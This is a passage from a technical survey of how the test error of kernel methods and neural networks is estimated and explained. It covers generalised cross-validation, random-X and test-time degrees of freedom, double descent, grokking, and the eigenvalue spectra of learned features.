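| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34, pretrained | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50, pretrained | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| Food-101, ResNet-101, pretrained | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

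Fitting more training examples requires a larger weight norm, but test error falls as examples are added, so the norm correlates with test error in the wrong direction. This happened on Fashion-MNIST even without a ridge penalty.

A correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence than the sizes of the prediction errors, because each correlation covers a single network on a single data set, where the test error varies greatly with sample size and ridge parameter. More than 90% of the predictions from generalised cross-validation were within 0.09 of the true test error, in both absolute and relative terms, including cases where the training error was far below the test error. The predictions were least accurate when nλ was small. The formula also predicted how fast the error of the best-tuned model falls with more data. On CIFAR-100, the predicted and measured exponents were both 0.124, while the eigenvalue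 formula gave 0.070.

### Why pretrained features predict better

Wei and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of the pretrained tangent kernels fell more slowly than those of the random ones, so the pretrained kernels had a higher effective dimension. One might have expected a lower one, with pretraining compressing images into a few important directions.

They explained the better predictions by alignment, meaning how much of the target lies along the leading eigenvectors. They assumed that the ith eigenvalue falls as i^(−α) and that the squared true weight along the ith eigenvector varies as i^(−δ). Without noise, the test error of the best-tuned ridge regression should fall as n^(−(α + δ − 1)).

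Sample eigenvalues converge too slowly to estimate α from them directly, even with thousands of images. Wei and colleagues instead measured how the average eigenvalue of K⁻¹ grows with n, which shows how fast the effective ridge falls. They estimated δ from a similar quantity that includes the labels.

| Data | Features | α | δ | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Random | 1.66 | −0.46 | 0.195 | 0.166 |
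| Fashion-MNIST | Pretrained | 1.35 | −0.15 | 0.204 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 1.54 | −0.47 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pretrained | 1.27 | −0.09 | 0.181 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random | 1.48 | −0.47 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100 | Pretrained | 1.26 | −0.13 | 0.128 | 0.124 |

Pretraining lowers α, which by itself would slow learning, but it raises δ by more. On CIFAR-100, ten times as much data would lower the error by only 3% with random features, but by 25% with pretrained ones. The benefit of pretraining is small on Fashion-MNIST, whose greyscale pictures of clothing look little like ImageNet photographs.

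All the values of δ are negative, so the true weights grow along the later eigenvectors and their length is effectively infinite. This is another reason bounds based on the length of the weights fail here.

The comparison covers only three data sets and two sizes of ResNet, but the pattern is the same in all three pairs and is a clear counterexample to the idea that a lower effective dimension means better features.

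### Training a kernel to minimise the estimate

The estimator is differentiable, so gradient descent can minimise it. In *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE*, Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025) adjusted a network's weights this way to minimise the estimated test error of its tangent kernel, without training the network's own output. They then used the resulting kernel for ridge regression.

They compared it with the same network trained in the ordinary way, and with ridge regression on that trained network's tangent kernel. On simulated data, the new kernel had the lowest test error, the trained network's kernel came second and the network itself came last. The new kernel also did best on MNIST and Higgs with 1,000 training examples, although the margin on MNIST was small. The largest comparison used 121 classification data sets from the UCI repository, most of them with fewer than 5,000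 examples:

| Method | Average accuracy | Average rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel trained on the estimator | 85.45% | 18.3 |
| Recursive feature machine | 85.37% | 17.8 |
| Tangent kernel of the trained network | 85.13% | 19.5 |
| Laplace kernel | 83.76% | 28.5 |
| Random forest | 81.96% | 33.5 |
| Trained network | 79.37% | 44.1 |

(A recursive feature machine is a kernel method that repeatedly reweights its inputs according to how strongly its predictions depend on them.)

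The top three are too close to separate. Schwab and colleagues reported each tangent kernel method's highest test accuracy over a grid of settings, which favours whichever method varies more between settings. The large gap between the kernels and the network is more convincing, but it comes from small tabular data sets, where neural networks are often not the best choice. The method also needs an n × n kernel matrix, so it scales poorly to large data sets.

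The estimator's derivation also assumes that the kernel doesn't depend on the training labels, but here the labels determine the kernel. Suppose training produced a matrix K/n with eigenvalue 9.9 along the label vector and zero in every other direction. With λ = 0.1, the estimate would be about 0.0001 times the average squared label, however badly the kernel predicted labels for new inputs. A network's tangent kernel is restricted in form, which may be why the method works in practice, but Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that it has no theoretical guarantees yet.

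### Where the estimate fails

Generalised cross-validation, applied to the tangent kernel of an ordinary network after training, cannot predict the network's test error because of the same dependence on labels. Wei and colleagues avoided the problem because their features came from ImageNet or from random weights, not from the data sets they tested.

The trained kernel captures much of what the network has learned. In *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026), a network that predicts the critical temperatures of materials had errors of 2.11 and 7.20 kelvin on two measures. Ridge regression had errors of 2.24 and 7.61 kelvin with the network's trained tangent kernel, and 21.7 and 31.9 kelvin with its untrained one. So almost all of the useful structure arose during training, which a formula for fixed features leaves out.

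The formula also predicts squared error, not the share of misclassified examples. Wei and colleagues list predicting classification accuracy under logistic regression as an open problem.

The estimate also requires the training examples to be independent. Duplicating each of the 100 examples in the pure-noise calculation gives 200 examples but leaves the fit, its training error and its degrees of freedom unchanged. The ratio df/n therefore halves, and the estimate drops from 1.13 to 0.45. This is below the noise variance, which is the lowest expected test error any method can achieve.

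Exact copies are easy to remove, but measurements taken close together in time cause the same problem. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, show that generalised cross-validation and earlier corrections to it can be badly wrong for such data, with some overestimating the test error and others underestimating it. They derive a version that is accurate in the limit of many examples and features. It requires an estimate of how the examples are correlated and assumes that the noise has the same correlations as the inputs.

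Atanasov and colleagues show that no correction of this kind can exist when the noise has different correlations, or when the test inputs have a different covariance from the training inputs, because the training error is then no longer proportional to the test error. For example, enlarging the small eigenvalues of the two-level spectrum in the test data alone raises the test error but leaves the estimate unchanged.

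## Degrees of freedom measured on new inputs, from 2020

Efron's optimism theorem gives the gap between a model's training error and its error on new labels at the same inputs. Statisticians call this the fixed-X setting, because the inputs X stay fixed while the labels change. Machine learning usually concerns the random-X setting, in which the model must also predict at new inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, which appeared in a journal in 2020, worked out how the two gaps differ:

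gap at new inputs = gap at the training inputs + excess bias + excess variance

Excess bias is the amount by which the squared bias at new inputs exceeds the squared bias at the training inputs, and excess variance is the same difference for the variance. For least squares with no more features than examples, they proved that neither can be negative, whatever the true function and the distribution of the inputs. If the features are Gaussian and the linear model is correct, the excess bias is zero and the gap at new inputs is

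σ²(p/n + p/(n − p − 1))

instead of 2σ²p/n. With 100 examples and σ² = 1, five features give 0.103 instead of 0.10, so the distinction hardly matters. With 50 features the gap is 1.52 instead of 1.00, and with 90 it is 10.9 instead of 1.8.

Adding the new gap to the training error gives a random-X version of Mallows's correction. Estimating σ² from the same fit gives a result close to generalised cross-validation, within about 1% for 50 features and 100 examples.

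Rosset and Tibshirani proved that a heavy enough ridge penalty makes the excess variance negative, meaning the variance is lower at new inputs than at the training inputs. In the previous section, the two-level spectrum had a lower error at new inputs than at the training inputs even with a light penalty, because its thousand low-variance directions also act as a penalty.

Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, argues that evaluating models at new inputs also changes textbook intuitions about bias and variance. For example, a nearest-neighbour model that copies the label of the single closest training example has no bias at the training inputs, because the closest example is the input itself. It does have bias at a new input, because the neighbour's true value is different. The most flexible model, which is the least biased at the training inputs,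 may therefore not be the least biased at new ones.

### Test-time effective parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, adapted the older count to new inputs. Many methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels,

prediction at x = s₁(x)y₁ + … + s_n(x)y_n

If the label weights s_i(x) don't depend on the labels, noise in the labels gives this prediction a variance of σ² times the squared length of the weight vector. For least squares, the squared length averages p/n over the training inputs, so n times the average is p. Curth and colleagues use the same formula for any set of inputs:

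effective parameters = n × the average squared length of the label weights

They chose this definition over the trace of the hat matrix because the trace measures each label's effect on its own fitted value, and a new input has no label in the training data.

A model that averages the k nearest labels gives each a weight of 1/k, so the squared length of its weight vector is 1/k and it has n/k effective parameters. For any method whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the effective parameter count lies between 1 and n, and dividing n by this count gives an effective number of neighbours. Minimum-norm regression can have more than n effective parameters because its weights can be negative and needn't add up to 1.

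### Three double descent curves taken apart

Curth and colleagues repeated the experiments of Belkin and colleagues with decision trees, boosting and random features on 10,000 MNIST digits. In each case, they found that the method of adding parameters changed at the peak.

With trees, Belkin and colleagues had to switch from adding leaves to averaging more trees because a single tree can't have more leaves than there are training examples. When Curth and colleagues varied one quantity at a time, the second descent disappeared. Test error was U-shaped or levelled off as they grew a fixed number of trees, and it fell steadily as they added trees with a fixed number of leaves. They could move the peak, or remove it, by starting to average earlier. The boosting experiment made a similar switch, from adding rounds of boosting to adding boosted models.

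Curth and colleagues prove that minimum-norm regression with more features than examples makes the same predictions as least squares on n principal components of those features, where n is the number of examples. Adding random features therefore increases the number of fitted weights only until there are n features. Beyond that, the number of fitted components stays at n, and new features only change what the components are.

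They separated the two effects by choosing the number of components themselves. Test error was U-shaped in the number of components, but when that number was fixed, it fell steadily as they added features. Alternating between adding components and adding features produced several peaks in test error, some in models that never fitted all their labels.

Extra features help because they keep the smallest eigenvalues away from zero, as explained earlier. Curth and colleagues saw this in their own features, where the ratio of the largest singular value to the smaller ones fell as they added more features (singular values are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues).

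In all three experiments, the effective parameters on test images rose up to the peak and fell after it. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this count instead of the number of parameters, the second descent folded back over the first part of the curve. They conclude that double descent in these methods doesn't contradict the traditional U-shape.

The reanalysis is convincing for trees and boosting, where the experimenters chose when to switch. It is less convincing for regression, where the error still peaks and falls again when only the number of features changes. The folded plots also show a separate curve for each number of extra features, not a single U-shaped curve. The curves for more features lie lower, so two models with the same effective count can have different test errors.

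The result for regression is also partly circular. For a linear smoother, σ²/n times the test-time count is exactly the variance part of the test error. Zhao attributes double descent largely to variance that rises and then falls, so plotting test error against the count is close to plotting the error against its own largest part. *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (2025) uses the length of the weight vector as the horizontal axis instead. For independent features of variance 1 and labels that are pure noise, this axis has the same problem, because the squared length of the weights then equals the excess error.

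### A least-squares yardstick

Patil and colleagues apply their least-squares definition of degrees of freedom to the gap at new inputs, and call the result random-X degrees of freedom. Their reference is a correct linear model with d Gaussian features, so d solves

gap/σ² = d/n + d/(n − d − 1)

In units of σ², the first term is how far the training error of least squares falls below the noise variance, and the second is how far its test error rises above the noise variance. The right-hand side increases from zero to infinity as d goes from 0 to n − 1, so every nonnegative gap corresponds to exactly one d, which need not be an integer.

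This puts an upper limit on the count. Janson and colleagues had found a method with about 5,630 classical degrees of freedom on two labels, but its random-X degrees of freedom could be at most 1. The reference model's gap doesn't depend on the covariance of its features or on the true weights, and for large n and d the formula also holds for many non-Gaussian features.

The measure has two versions. The emergent version uses the model's gap on the real problem, including any excess bias. The intrinsic version uses its gap when the labels are pure noise, so it measures only the tendency to fit noise. *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* (2025) draws a similar distinction between optimism on the actual signal and optimism on white noise. For ridge regression and other penalised least-squares methods that are linear smoothers, the emergent version is never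 smaller than the intrinsic one.

### Two interpolating models

Consider two linear models that each fit 100 labels exactly. On new inputs, the average squared length of the label weights is 0.2 for the first model and 2 for the second. The first model's average is close to the 0.22 for the two-level spectrum without a ridge.

| Measure | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared length of label weights | 0.2 | 2 |
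| Classical degrees of freedom | 100 | 100 |
| Test-time effective parameters | 20 | 200 |
| Intrinsic random-X degrees of freedom | 43 | 69 |

We get the last row by supposing that the labels are pure noise. The training error is zero, so the gaps between test and training error equal the test errors, 1.2σ² and 3σ². Least squares has a gap of 1.2σ² with 43 features, since 0.43 + 43/56 is about 1.2, and a gap of 3σ² with 69. In 2021, Luan, Lee and Zhu proposed a count called the predictive model degrees of freedom, which divides the same gaps by 2σ²/n and gives 60 and 150.

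The first model is simpler by both newer measures, but the measures can disagree in other cases. The next table uses the earlier setup, with 100 examples, independent features of variance 1 and pure-noise labels.

| Features | Excess error | Classical | Test-time effective parameters | Intrinsic random-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 50 | 102 | 50 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 90 | 1,000 | 90 |
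| 110 | 11.1 | 100 | 1,111 | 91 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 100 | 101 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 100 | 11 | 41 |

The test-time count is the same for the models with 10 and 1,000 features, which matches their equal excess errors. The intrinsic count is 10 for the smaller model and 41 for the larger, because it depends on the gap between test and training error, and the larger model has no training error. An interpolating model that gave every label zero weight in its predictions on new inputs would still have a gap of σ², which corresponds to 38 intrinsic degrees of freedom for 100 examples.

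A model with 43 random-X degrees of freedom therefore doesn't predict like least squares on 43 features, which has an excess error of 0.77σ², nearly four times that of the first interpolating model. However, for ordinary least squares the intrinsic count equals the number of features, but the test-time count is already twice as large at 50 features.

### What the emergent count adds to the test error

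Emergent degrees of freedom can't explain a model's test error, because calculating them requires an estimate of that error. Patil and colleagues presume such an estimate and suggest getting it by cross-validation. Once the noise variance σ² is fixed, the emergent degrees of freedom of an interpolating model depend only on its test error, so ranking such models by emergent degrees of freedom is the same as ranking them by test error. The noise variance is also hard to estimate, and Patil and colleagues propose using the test error of the best available model instead.

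Comparing the emergent count with the intrinsic one is more informative. For the two-level spectrum (ten eigenvalues of 1 and a thousand of 0.001), with 100 examples, no ridge, and noise and target each of variance 1, the formulas of the earlier sections give about 43 intrinsic degrees of freedom for any target. If the target lies along one of the ten large directions, the emergent count is also about 43. If it lies along a small direction, which the model mostly fails to learn, the emergent count is 61, and the extra 18 come from bias.

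Patil and colleagues extend this to test inputs with a different distribution. They calculate the count with and without a signal and with and without the shift, and average over the two orders of adding them. In one simulation with 200 examples and 100 features, nearest neighbours had the lowest intrinsic count, ridge regression had the smallest contribution from bias (the true function was linear), and random forests had the smallest contribution from the shift.

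Their simulations also show that a method with fewer degrees of freedom doesn't necessarily predict better than one with more. On the linear problem without a shift, the best ridge regression had a lower test error than the best nearest-neighbour model, but far more emergent degrees of freedom. On data designed to suit random forests, the best forest predicted better than both and had far more degrees of freedom than either.

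The count is a better guide within one family of models. With 2,000 examples, both random-X counts fell as Patil and colleagues added trees to a forest that already fitted its labels. In another simulation, with 100 examples and up to 300 features, the best minimum-norm model had more features than examples but relatively few emergent degrees of freedom.

### Choosing a model without test labels

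The test-time count has a practical advantage over the emergent one, because calculating it requires new inputs but not their labels. Curth and colleagues tried using it to choose between boosted-tree models. They varied tree size and learning rate and found that, among the combinations that fitted the training data almost exactly, those with fewer test-time effective parameters tended to have lower test error. They call this evidence anecdotal.

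The method can't work for interpolating models in general. A model could return the stored label at each training input and zero everywhere else. It would fit the training data perfectly and have no effective parameters at new inputs, but it would have learned nothing. The 1,000-feature model in the table is a milder case, since it keeps only about a tenth of any signal on average. The count is useful for choosing between models with similar bias, but checking that their biases are similar requires labels or some knowledge of the target. The intrinsic count has the same limitation.

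*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) bases its label-free selection on information instead of label weights. It calls a model sufficient if its output keeps everything needed for the best possible decision, and defines a sufficient model's excess complexity as the information in its output beyond that decision. If the inputs carry 19 bits and the best decision needs 1, a model that outputs the whole input has an excess of 18 bits, while one that outputs a sufficient 3-bit summary has an excess of 2 bits. This measure also requires the model to be sufficient, which is hard to check without labels. Low information doesn't establish sufficiency, because a constant output has no information and usually isn't sufficient.

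### Following a network step by step

*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) approximates a neural network's predictions as a weighted sum of its training labels, a form they don't obviously have. The tangent-kernel approach of an earlier section makes a single linear approximation around the initial weights, which fails once the features change. The 2024 method makes a new approximation at every training step and adds up the results.

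With squared error, each step changes the weights by an amount that is linear in the current errors on the training examples. If a step is small, the prediction at any input x changes by about the gradient at x times the change in the weights. Write s_t(x) for the row of label weights after t steps, with s₀(x) = 0. Then

s_t(x) = s_{t−1}(x) + η k_t(x)(I − S_{t−1})

where η is the learning rate and S_{t−1} is the matrix of label weights at the training inputs. The row k_t(x) holds the current tangent-kernel values between x and the examples in the batch, divided by the batch size, with zeros for all other examples. The prediction is s_t(x)y plus a term that comes from the network's initial output. If the kernel never changed and every batch contained all the examples, S_t would be the hat matrix of gradient descent stopped after t steps.

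The approximation was tested on a three-layer network of width 200, trained to tell 3s from 5s on 1,000 MNIST images. At small learning rates the approximation error was negligible, and orders of magnitude smaller than that of a single approximation around the initial weights. The error grew with the learning rate. AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser with weight decay, needed smaller learning rates because it takes larger steps than plain gradient descent.

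In networks with one hidden layer, trained to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, test error showed the usual double descent as width increased, rising to a peak and then falling again. The number of effective parameters measured on the training images kept rising with width, but the number measured on the test images fell once the networks were wide enough to fit all the training labels. This extends the earlier finding to networks that learn features, although these networks are very small by current standards.

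In a network that learns features, both the label weights and the hat matrix depend on the labels. The count therefore measures how widely the trained network averages over its labels, but not its full response to a change in them. The same is true of trees, which use the labels to choose their splits. Curth and colleagues acknowledge that the variance formula is not exact when the weights depend on the labels.

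Label weights can also behave differently on unusual inputs. Jeffares and colleagues show that a boosted-tree model has the same form as their approximation, with a kernel built from trees in place of the tangent kernel. The tree kernel's values are never negative and add up to 1 at every input, whereas tangent-kernel values have no upper limit. They tested both kinds of model on house-price data, using growing proportions of inputs far from the centre of the data. The network's kernel took more extreme values on those inputs, and the network's error grew faster than the trees'.

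### Grokking

In grokking, a network's test accuracy rises long after its training accuracy has reached its maximum. Power and colleagues reported the effect in 2022 in small networks trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic. Grokking is a useful test for complexity measures because the architecture, the number of parameters and the training data stay the same while the test error changes.

Researchers have disagreed about the cause of grokking. Liu and colleagues attributed it to weight decay, which slowly shrinks the weights, and produced it on MNIST by starting from unusually large weights. But Kumar and colleagues found it in a polynomial regression task in which the weights grew. Jeffares and colleagues repeated both experiments and calculated the effective parameters throughout. In both, test error fell late in training, when the effective parameter counts on training and test inputs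 diverged. In further experiments, test error improved later when the counts diverged later.

Keeping the approximation accurate on MNIST required a lower learning rate, which also made the grokking less dramatic. When the MNIST network started from weights of ordinary size, it learned to generalise in about 100 steps instead of 100,000 and used far fewer effective parameters.

Grokking can also occur without any change in the features, as *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves for ridge regression trained by gradient descent from random weights. Along a direction in which the training inputs have variance s, an eigenvalue of their covariance, the weight's distance from its final value shrinks in proportion to exp(−(s + λ)t), where λ is the strength of the weight decay and t is the number of steps times the learning rate. When there are more features than examples, s is zero in some directions,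 and only weight decay removes the random initial weights there, in proportion to exp(−λt). These weights affect predictions at new inputs but not the training error.

With a smallest nonzero eigenvalue of 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the first process takes at most 46 units of time to remove 99% of the initial discrepancy, and the second takes about 46,000. A smaller weight decay lengthens the delay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) shows a similar sequence in a small two-layer network fitted to 12 points. The training loss quickly fell to zero while the test loss stayed flat. The test loss then fell as the weights slowly shrank.

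The effective-parameter count would not reveal grokking of the kind in the ridge example. The leftover initial weights don't depend on the labels, so they belong to the separate term for the initial output. The label weights, and therefore both counts, settle within about 46 units of time, but the test error keeps falling for thousands more. So although the two counts separated during grokking in both experiments of Jeffares and colleagues, their separation isn't a general explanation of it.

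Jeffares and van der Schaar, two of the three inventors of the network measure, now doubt that grokking matters much in practice. They argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that it appears mainly on small algorithmic data sets, weakens as the data set grows, and on other kinds of data requires initial weights much larger than usual. They still consider such effects useful for testing general theories of learning. The next section describes attempts to predict grokking from the entropy of the features' spectrum.

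### The cost at larger scale

The step-by-step method needs the gradient of the output for every training and test example at every step, whereas ordinary training needs only an average over one batch. The label weights also take up a lot of memory. For 50,000 training examples, the matrix S_t has 2.5 billion entries, or about 10 gigabytes at standard precision, and it changes at every step. Jeffares and colleagues expect the method to be impractical for very large networks without further approximations. No one appears to have published a larger application since 2025, so it isn't known whether test-time effective parameters behave the same way in modern image or language models.

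Grant and Wu's 2022 workshop paper, *Predicting generalization with degrees of freedom in neural networks*, proposes a measure that might need less computation. It is inspired by classical degrees of freedom, depends on the whole training procedure and, they say, can be approximated efficiently. They report that it correlates strongly with generalisation in the double-descent regime. That is a weaker test than predicting the error of new architectures or data sets, since several different measures, including MacKay's count and the path-norm, have also followed a double descent curve.

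## What the covariance spectrum of trained features shows, from 2021

Computing the covariance spectrum of a network's features takes one pass over some inputs and one eigenvalue calculation, with no labels or retraining. This makes it practical for networks far too large for the step-by-step method of the previous section. The spectrum is hard to interpret, though, because the kernel formulas don't cover features that training has fitted to the labels.

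At initialisation the weights are random, and most eigenvalues of the feature covariance form a continuous bulk, much like the Marchenko–Pastur distribution that sampling noise produces. Feature learning pushes a few eigenvalues out of this bulk. In the cases that theorists have solved, the eigenvectors of these outliers point in directions that matter for the task.

### An eigenvalue leaves the bulk

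In *A self consistent theory of Gaussian Processes captures feature learning effects*, Naveh and Ringel (2021) studied a small convolutional network without activation functions. The network cuts each input into N windows of S numbers and applies the same C filters to every window. They trained it on labels from a similar network with a single filter, w*, using weight decay and noisy gradient descent until the weights settled into a steady distribution, then computed the covariance of the C learned filters. Because the hidden units are linear and the inputs are independent with variance 1, the covariance of the units' outputs at any one window has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the filter covariance, up to a constant factor.

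On average this matrix is close to the identity plus (a/C)·w*w*ᵀ, where a depends on the noise and the amount of data. The C filters act like C samples in S dimensions, so the direction w* produces a visible outlier only if a/C exceeds √(S/C), the threshold from the background section. As C grows, a/C falls faster than the threshold, and the two are equal at C = a²/S. In one experiment, this predicted crossing was at 473 filters. One eigenvalue was clearly separate from the bulk when there were fewer filters, and its eigenvector overlapped with w*, but with many more filters the spectrum looked like pure Marchenko–Pastur noise.

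A network can therefore have learned features even if its spectrum shows no outlier. The signal from w* appears at every width when averaged over many trained networks, but noise hides it in any single wide network. The learned features still affect prediction. Naveh and Ringel estimate that the network needs on the order of √(CNS) examples, compared with NS for its infinitely wide version, a kernel method that can't exploit the shared filters.

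### One large gradient step

For nonlinear networks, the most complete results concern a two-layer network after a single gradient step. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, take inputs made of d independent Gaussian numbers and a target g(w*·x) that depends on only one direction, w*. The features are the outputs σ(w_j·x) of p hidden units, where σ is the activation function. Training has three stages:

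1. Draw a random unit-length weight vector w_j and a small output weight a_j for each hidden unit.
2. Take one gradient step on the hidden weights, with a learning rate proportional to d.
3. Freeze the hidden weights and fit the output weights by ridge regression on fresh examples.

They prove that the step changes the hidden weight matrix from W to W + uw*ᵀ, where u_j is proportional to unit j's initial output weight a_j, with an error that vanishes as d grows. The step must use slightly more than order d examples. The target must also have a linear component, because the main part of the gradient is the average of each label times its input. For a target such as (w*·x)², that average is zero, so it carries no information about w*.

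A random unit-length vector in 1,000 dimensions typically has an overlap of about 0.03 with w*. After the step, each unit's overlap with w* no longer shrinks as d grows, so the unit responds to w* about as strongly as to all the other directions combined.

The effect on the spectrum is easiest to see with linear units. Suppose d is 1,000, p is 2,000 and every u_j is 0.5 or −0.5. Before the step, the nonzero eigenvalues of the features' population covariance lie between about 0.2 and 5.8. The step adds an eigenvalue near ‖u‖² = 500. The features' component along the corresponding eigenvector is almost exactly proportional to w*·x, the only quantity the target depends on.

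With nonlinear units the bulk changes too. Dandi and colleagues derive the exact limits of its shape and of the test error as d, p, the learning rate and the number of fresh examples grow in proportion. In their example with ReLU units, the trained bulk is wider than the untrained one and has a longer tail. A 2023 result by Moniri and colleagues covers smaller steps, with a learning rate proportional to p^(1/2 + b). One spike appears when b is below 1/4, two when it is between 1/4 and 1/3, and three when it is between 1/3 and 3/8, and the number grows without limit as b approaches 1/2. The large step corresponds to b = 1/2, and Dandi and colleagues suggest that the tail is longer because some of the spikes have merged with the bulk and stretched it.

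The spectrum also contains "spurious spikes", one for each distinct value among the initial output weights. The name is a little misleading, because these eigenvalues carry information about the target. Units with the same output weight get the same push towards w*, so their average activity varies with w*·x. The number of distinct values also affects what the network can represent. With S-shaped units and a single value, it can express only monotonic functions of w*·x, while two values allow some non-monotonic ones. In an experiment with ReLU units, going from one value to two lowered the test error considerably.

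The fresh examples in the third stage make the analysis much easier. Their labels had no influence on the features, so ridge regression on these examples is an ordinary linear smoother again, and the trace of the hat matrix is a valid count of its degrees of freedom. However, practitioners usually train all the layers on the same data, for many steps.

### Learned noise, unlearned features and imprecise features

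Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, studied networks after full training instead of after a single step. Their main example is a network whose hidden units square their inputs. It computes xᵀSx minus a constant, where S is proportional to WᵀW, and training it with weight decay amounts to fitting S with a penalty on the sum of its eigenvalues. The labels come from another matrix, S*, with added noise, and the eigenvalues of S* fall as a power law.

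The spectrum here is that of the trained weights. But if the inputs are independent with variance 1, the nonzero eigenvalues of S are proportional to those of the covariance matrix of the hidden units' values before squaring.

They find that training has the same effect on the spectrum as adding a random symmetric matrix to S*, subtracting a constant set by the weight decay from every eigenvalue of the sum, and replacing negative results with zero. The random matrix's eigenvalues form a bulk between −2δ and 2δ, where δ is larger when the labels are noisier or the examples fewer. By the standard formulas for such sums, the addition moves an eigenvalue s of S* that is larger than δ to s + δ²/s, outside the bulk, and the squared overlap between its new and old eigenvectors is 1 − δ²/s². An eigenvalue smaller than δ produces no eigenvalue outside the bulk.

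The excess test error then splits into three parts:

- learned noise, which is whatever remains of the bulk after the subtraction
- unlearned features, which are the directions of S* that the bulk hides
- imprecision in the learned features, since each outlier has a slightly wrong size and direction

Suppose there are 100 dimensions, δ is 1, and S* has eigenvalues 4, 2 and 0.8, with the rest zero.

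| Eigenvalue of S* | Position after adding noise | Squared overlap with the true direction | After subtracting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.25 | 0.94 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | inside the bulk | near 0 | 0 |

If the weight decay subtracts nothing, the positive half of the bulk survives, and the total squared error in S is about 50, nearly all of it learned noise. Subtracting 2 removes the bulk and brings the total below 8, although it makes the two outliers too small. Defilippis and colleagues find that the best strategy in general is to use just enough weight decay to remove the bulk, or less if the bulk contributes little to the error. The error then falls at the best rate any method can achieve.

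With very light weight decay, more outliers emerge from the bulk as the number of examples n approaches d², but the test error rises because the learned noise grows faster. This is double descent in a network that learns features, and it shows that having more outliers does not always mean a lower test error.

These networks also need much less data than a fixed kernel. If the eigenvalues of S* fall as 1/i, the error with well-chosen weight decay falls as (n/d)^(−1/2), so learning begins once n exceeds d. A kernel that treats all quadratic functions alike needs on the order of d² examples.

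The derivation isn't a complete proof because it relies on formulas that mathematicians have proved for n proportional to d² but that Defilippis and colleagues only conjecture for other sample sizes. Simulations with up to 800 dimensions agreed closely with its predictions. The same three-part split holds for one other architecture, a linear network with a separate pair of weights for each input, but it is unknown whether it extends to ordinary deep networks.

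### Filtering layer by layer

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose a simplified account of how deeper networks choose their features. They consider layers trained in turn from very small initial weights. Let z_i be the features that the layer below computes for example i, with labels that average zero. Early in training, a layer's weights drift towards the average of y_i z_i, and they also grow along the eigenvectors of

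(1/n) × the sum over i of y_i z_i z_iᵀ

The label-weighted covariance is the empirical covariance with each example weighted by its label. For two equally common classes labelled 1 and −1, it is half the difference between the classes' covariances. Suppose one direction has variance 16 in both classes, and a second has variance 4 in one class and 0 in the other. The first direction has a much larger eigenvalue in the ordinary covariance. In the label-weighted matrix, its eigenvalue is 0, while the second direction's is 2 or −2, depending on which class has the variance of 4.

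Dandi and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. At each layer, it keeps the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues, projects the features onto them, and passes the result through a random nonlinear layer. A linear model fitted to the last layer makes the predictions. The algorithm does not use backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients through all the layers at once.

In an artificial problem with d inputs, the target is a quadratic function of √d hidden variables, each quadratic in the inputs, followed by a final nonlinearity. A fixed kernel needs at least about d⁴ examples to beat random guessing, while the algorithm needs somewhat more than d^2.5. For d = 100, ignoring constants, these figures are 100 million and 100,000 examples.

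The theory also predicts how much data is needed to learn each direction. A direction becomes learnable when its label-weighted average exceeds the sampling noise, which is at most about r√(D/n), where n is the number of examples, r is the typical scale of the noisiest remaining features, and D is their effective dimension. With r and D fixed, a direction with half the correlation with the label needs four times as many examples.

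An experiment on CIFAR-10 tested this with the task of telling animals from vehicles. It compared eigenvectors computed from n images in a three-layer model with eigenvectors computed from 60,000 images, averaging over 100 random subsets for each n. Each overlap rose sharply near the predicted n. This is good evidence for the noise formula, but the reference eigenvectors came from the same algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary networks learn these directions.

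In a second experiment, gradient descent moved the leading directions in each layer of a four-layer network towards those the algorithm had chosen. When the layers were trained one at a time, each layer's overlap with the algorithm's directions rose while that layer was training. This layer-by-layer pattern disappeared when all the layers were trained together, as is usual. The algorithm had lower test error than fixed random features and matched gradient descent early in training, but gradient descent did better with longer training on more data. Keeping more directions didn't always help, and the best number to keep stayed the same or rose with the number of examples. Dandi and colleagues present the algorithm as an illustration of the theory, not as a competitive training method.

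### Reducing a spectrum to one number

Most practical work uses neither labels nor a theory of outliers, but a single number that summarises the spectrum. The participation ratio has already appeared. For the entropy-based effective rank, divide each eigenvalue by their sum to get its share q_i, and compute

exp(−(the sum of q_i ln q_i))

Like the participation ratio, this equals m when m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Changing the running example (16, 4, 1, 0.25, 0.0625) shows how these two measures and the ridge degrees of freedom differ:

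| Spectrum | Participation ratio | Entropy-based effective rank | Ridge degrees of freedom, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.66 | 2.10 | 2.50 |
| Largest eigenvalue doubled | 1.34 | 1.67 | 2.53 |
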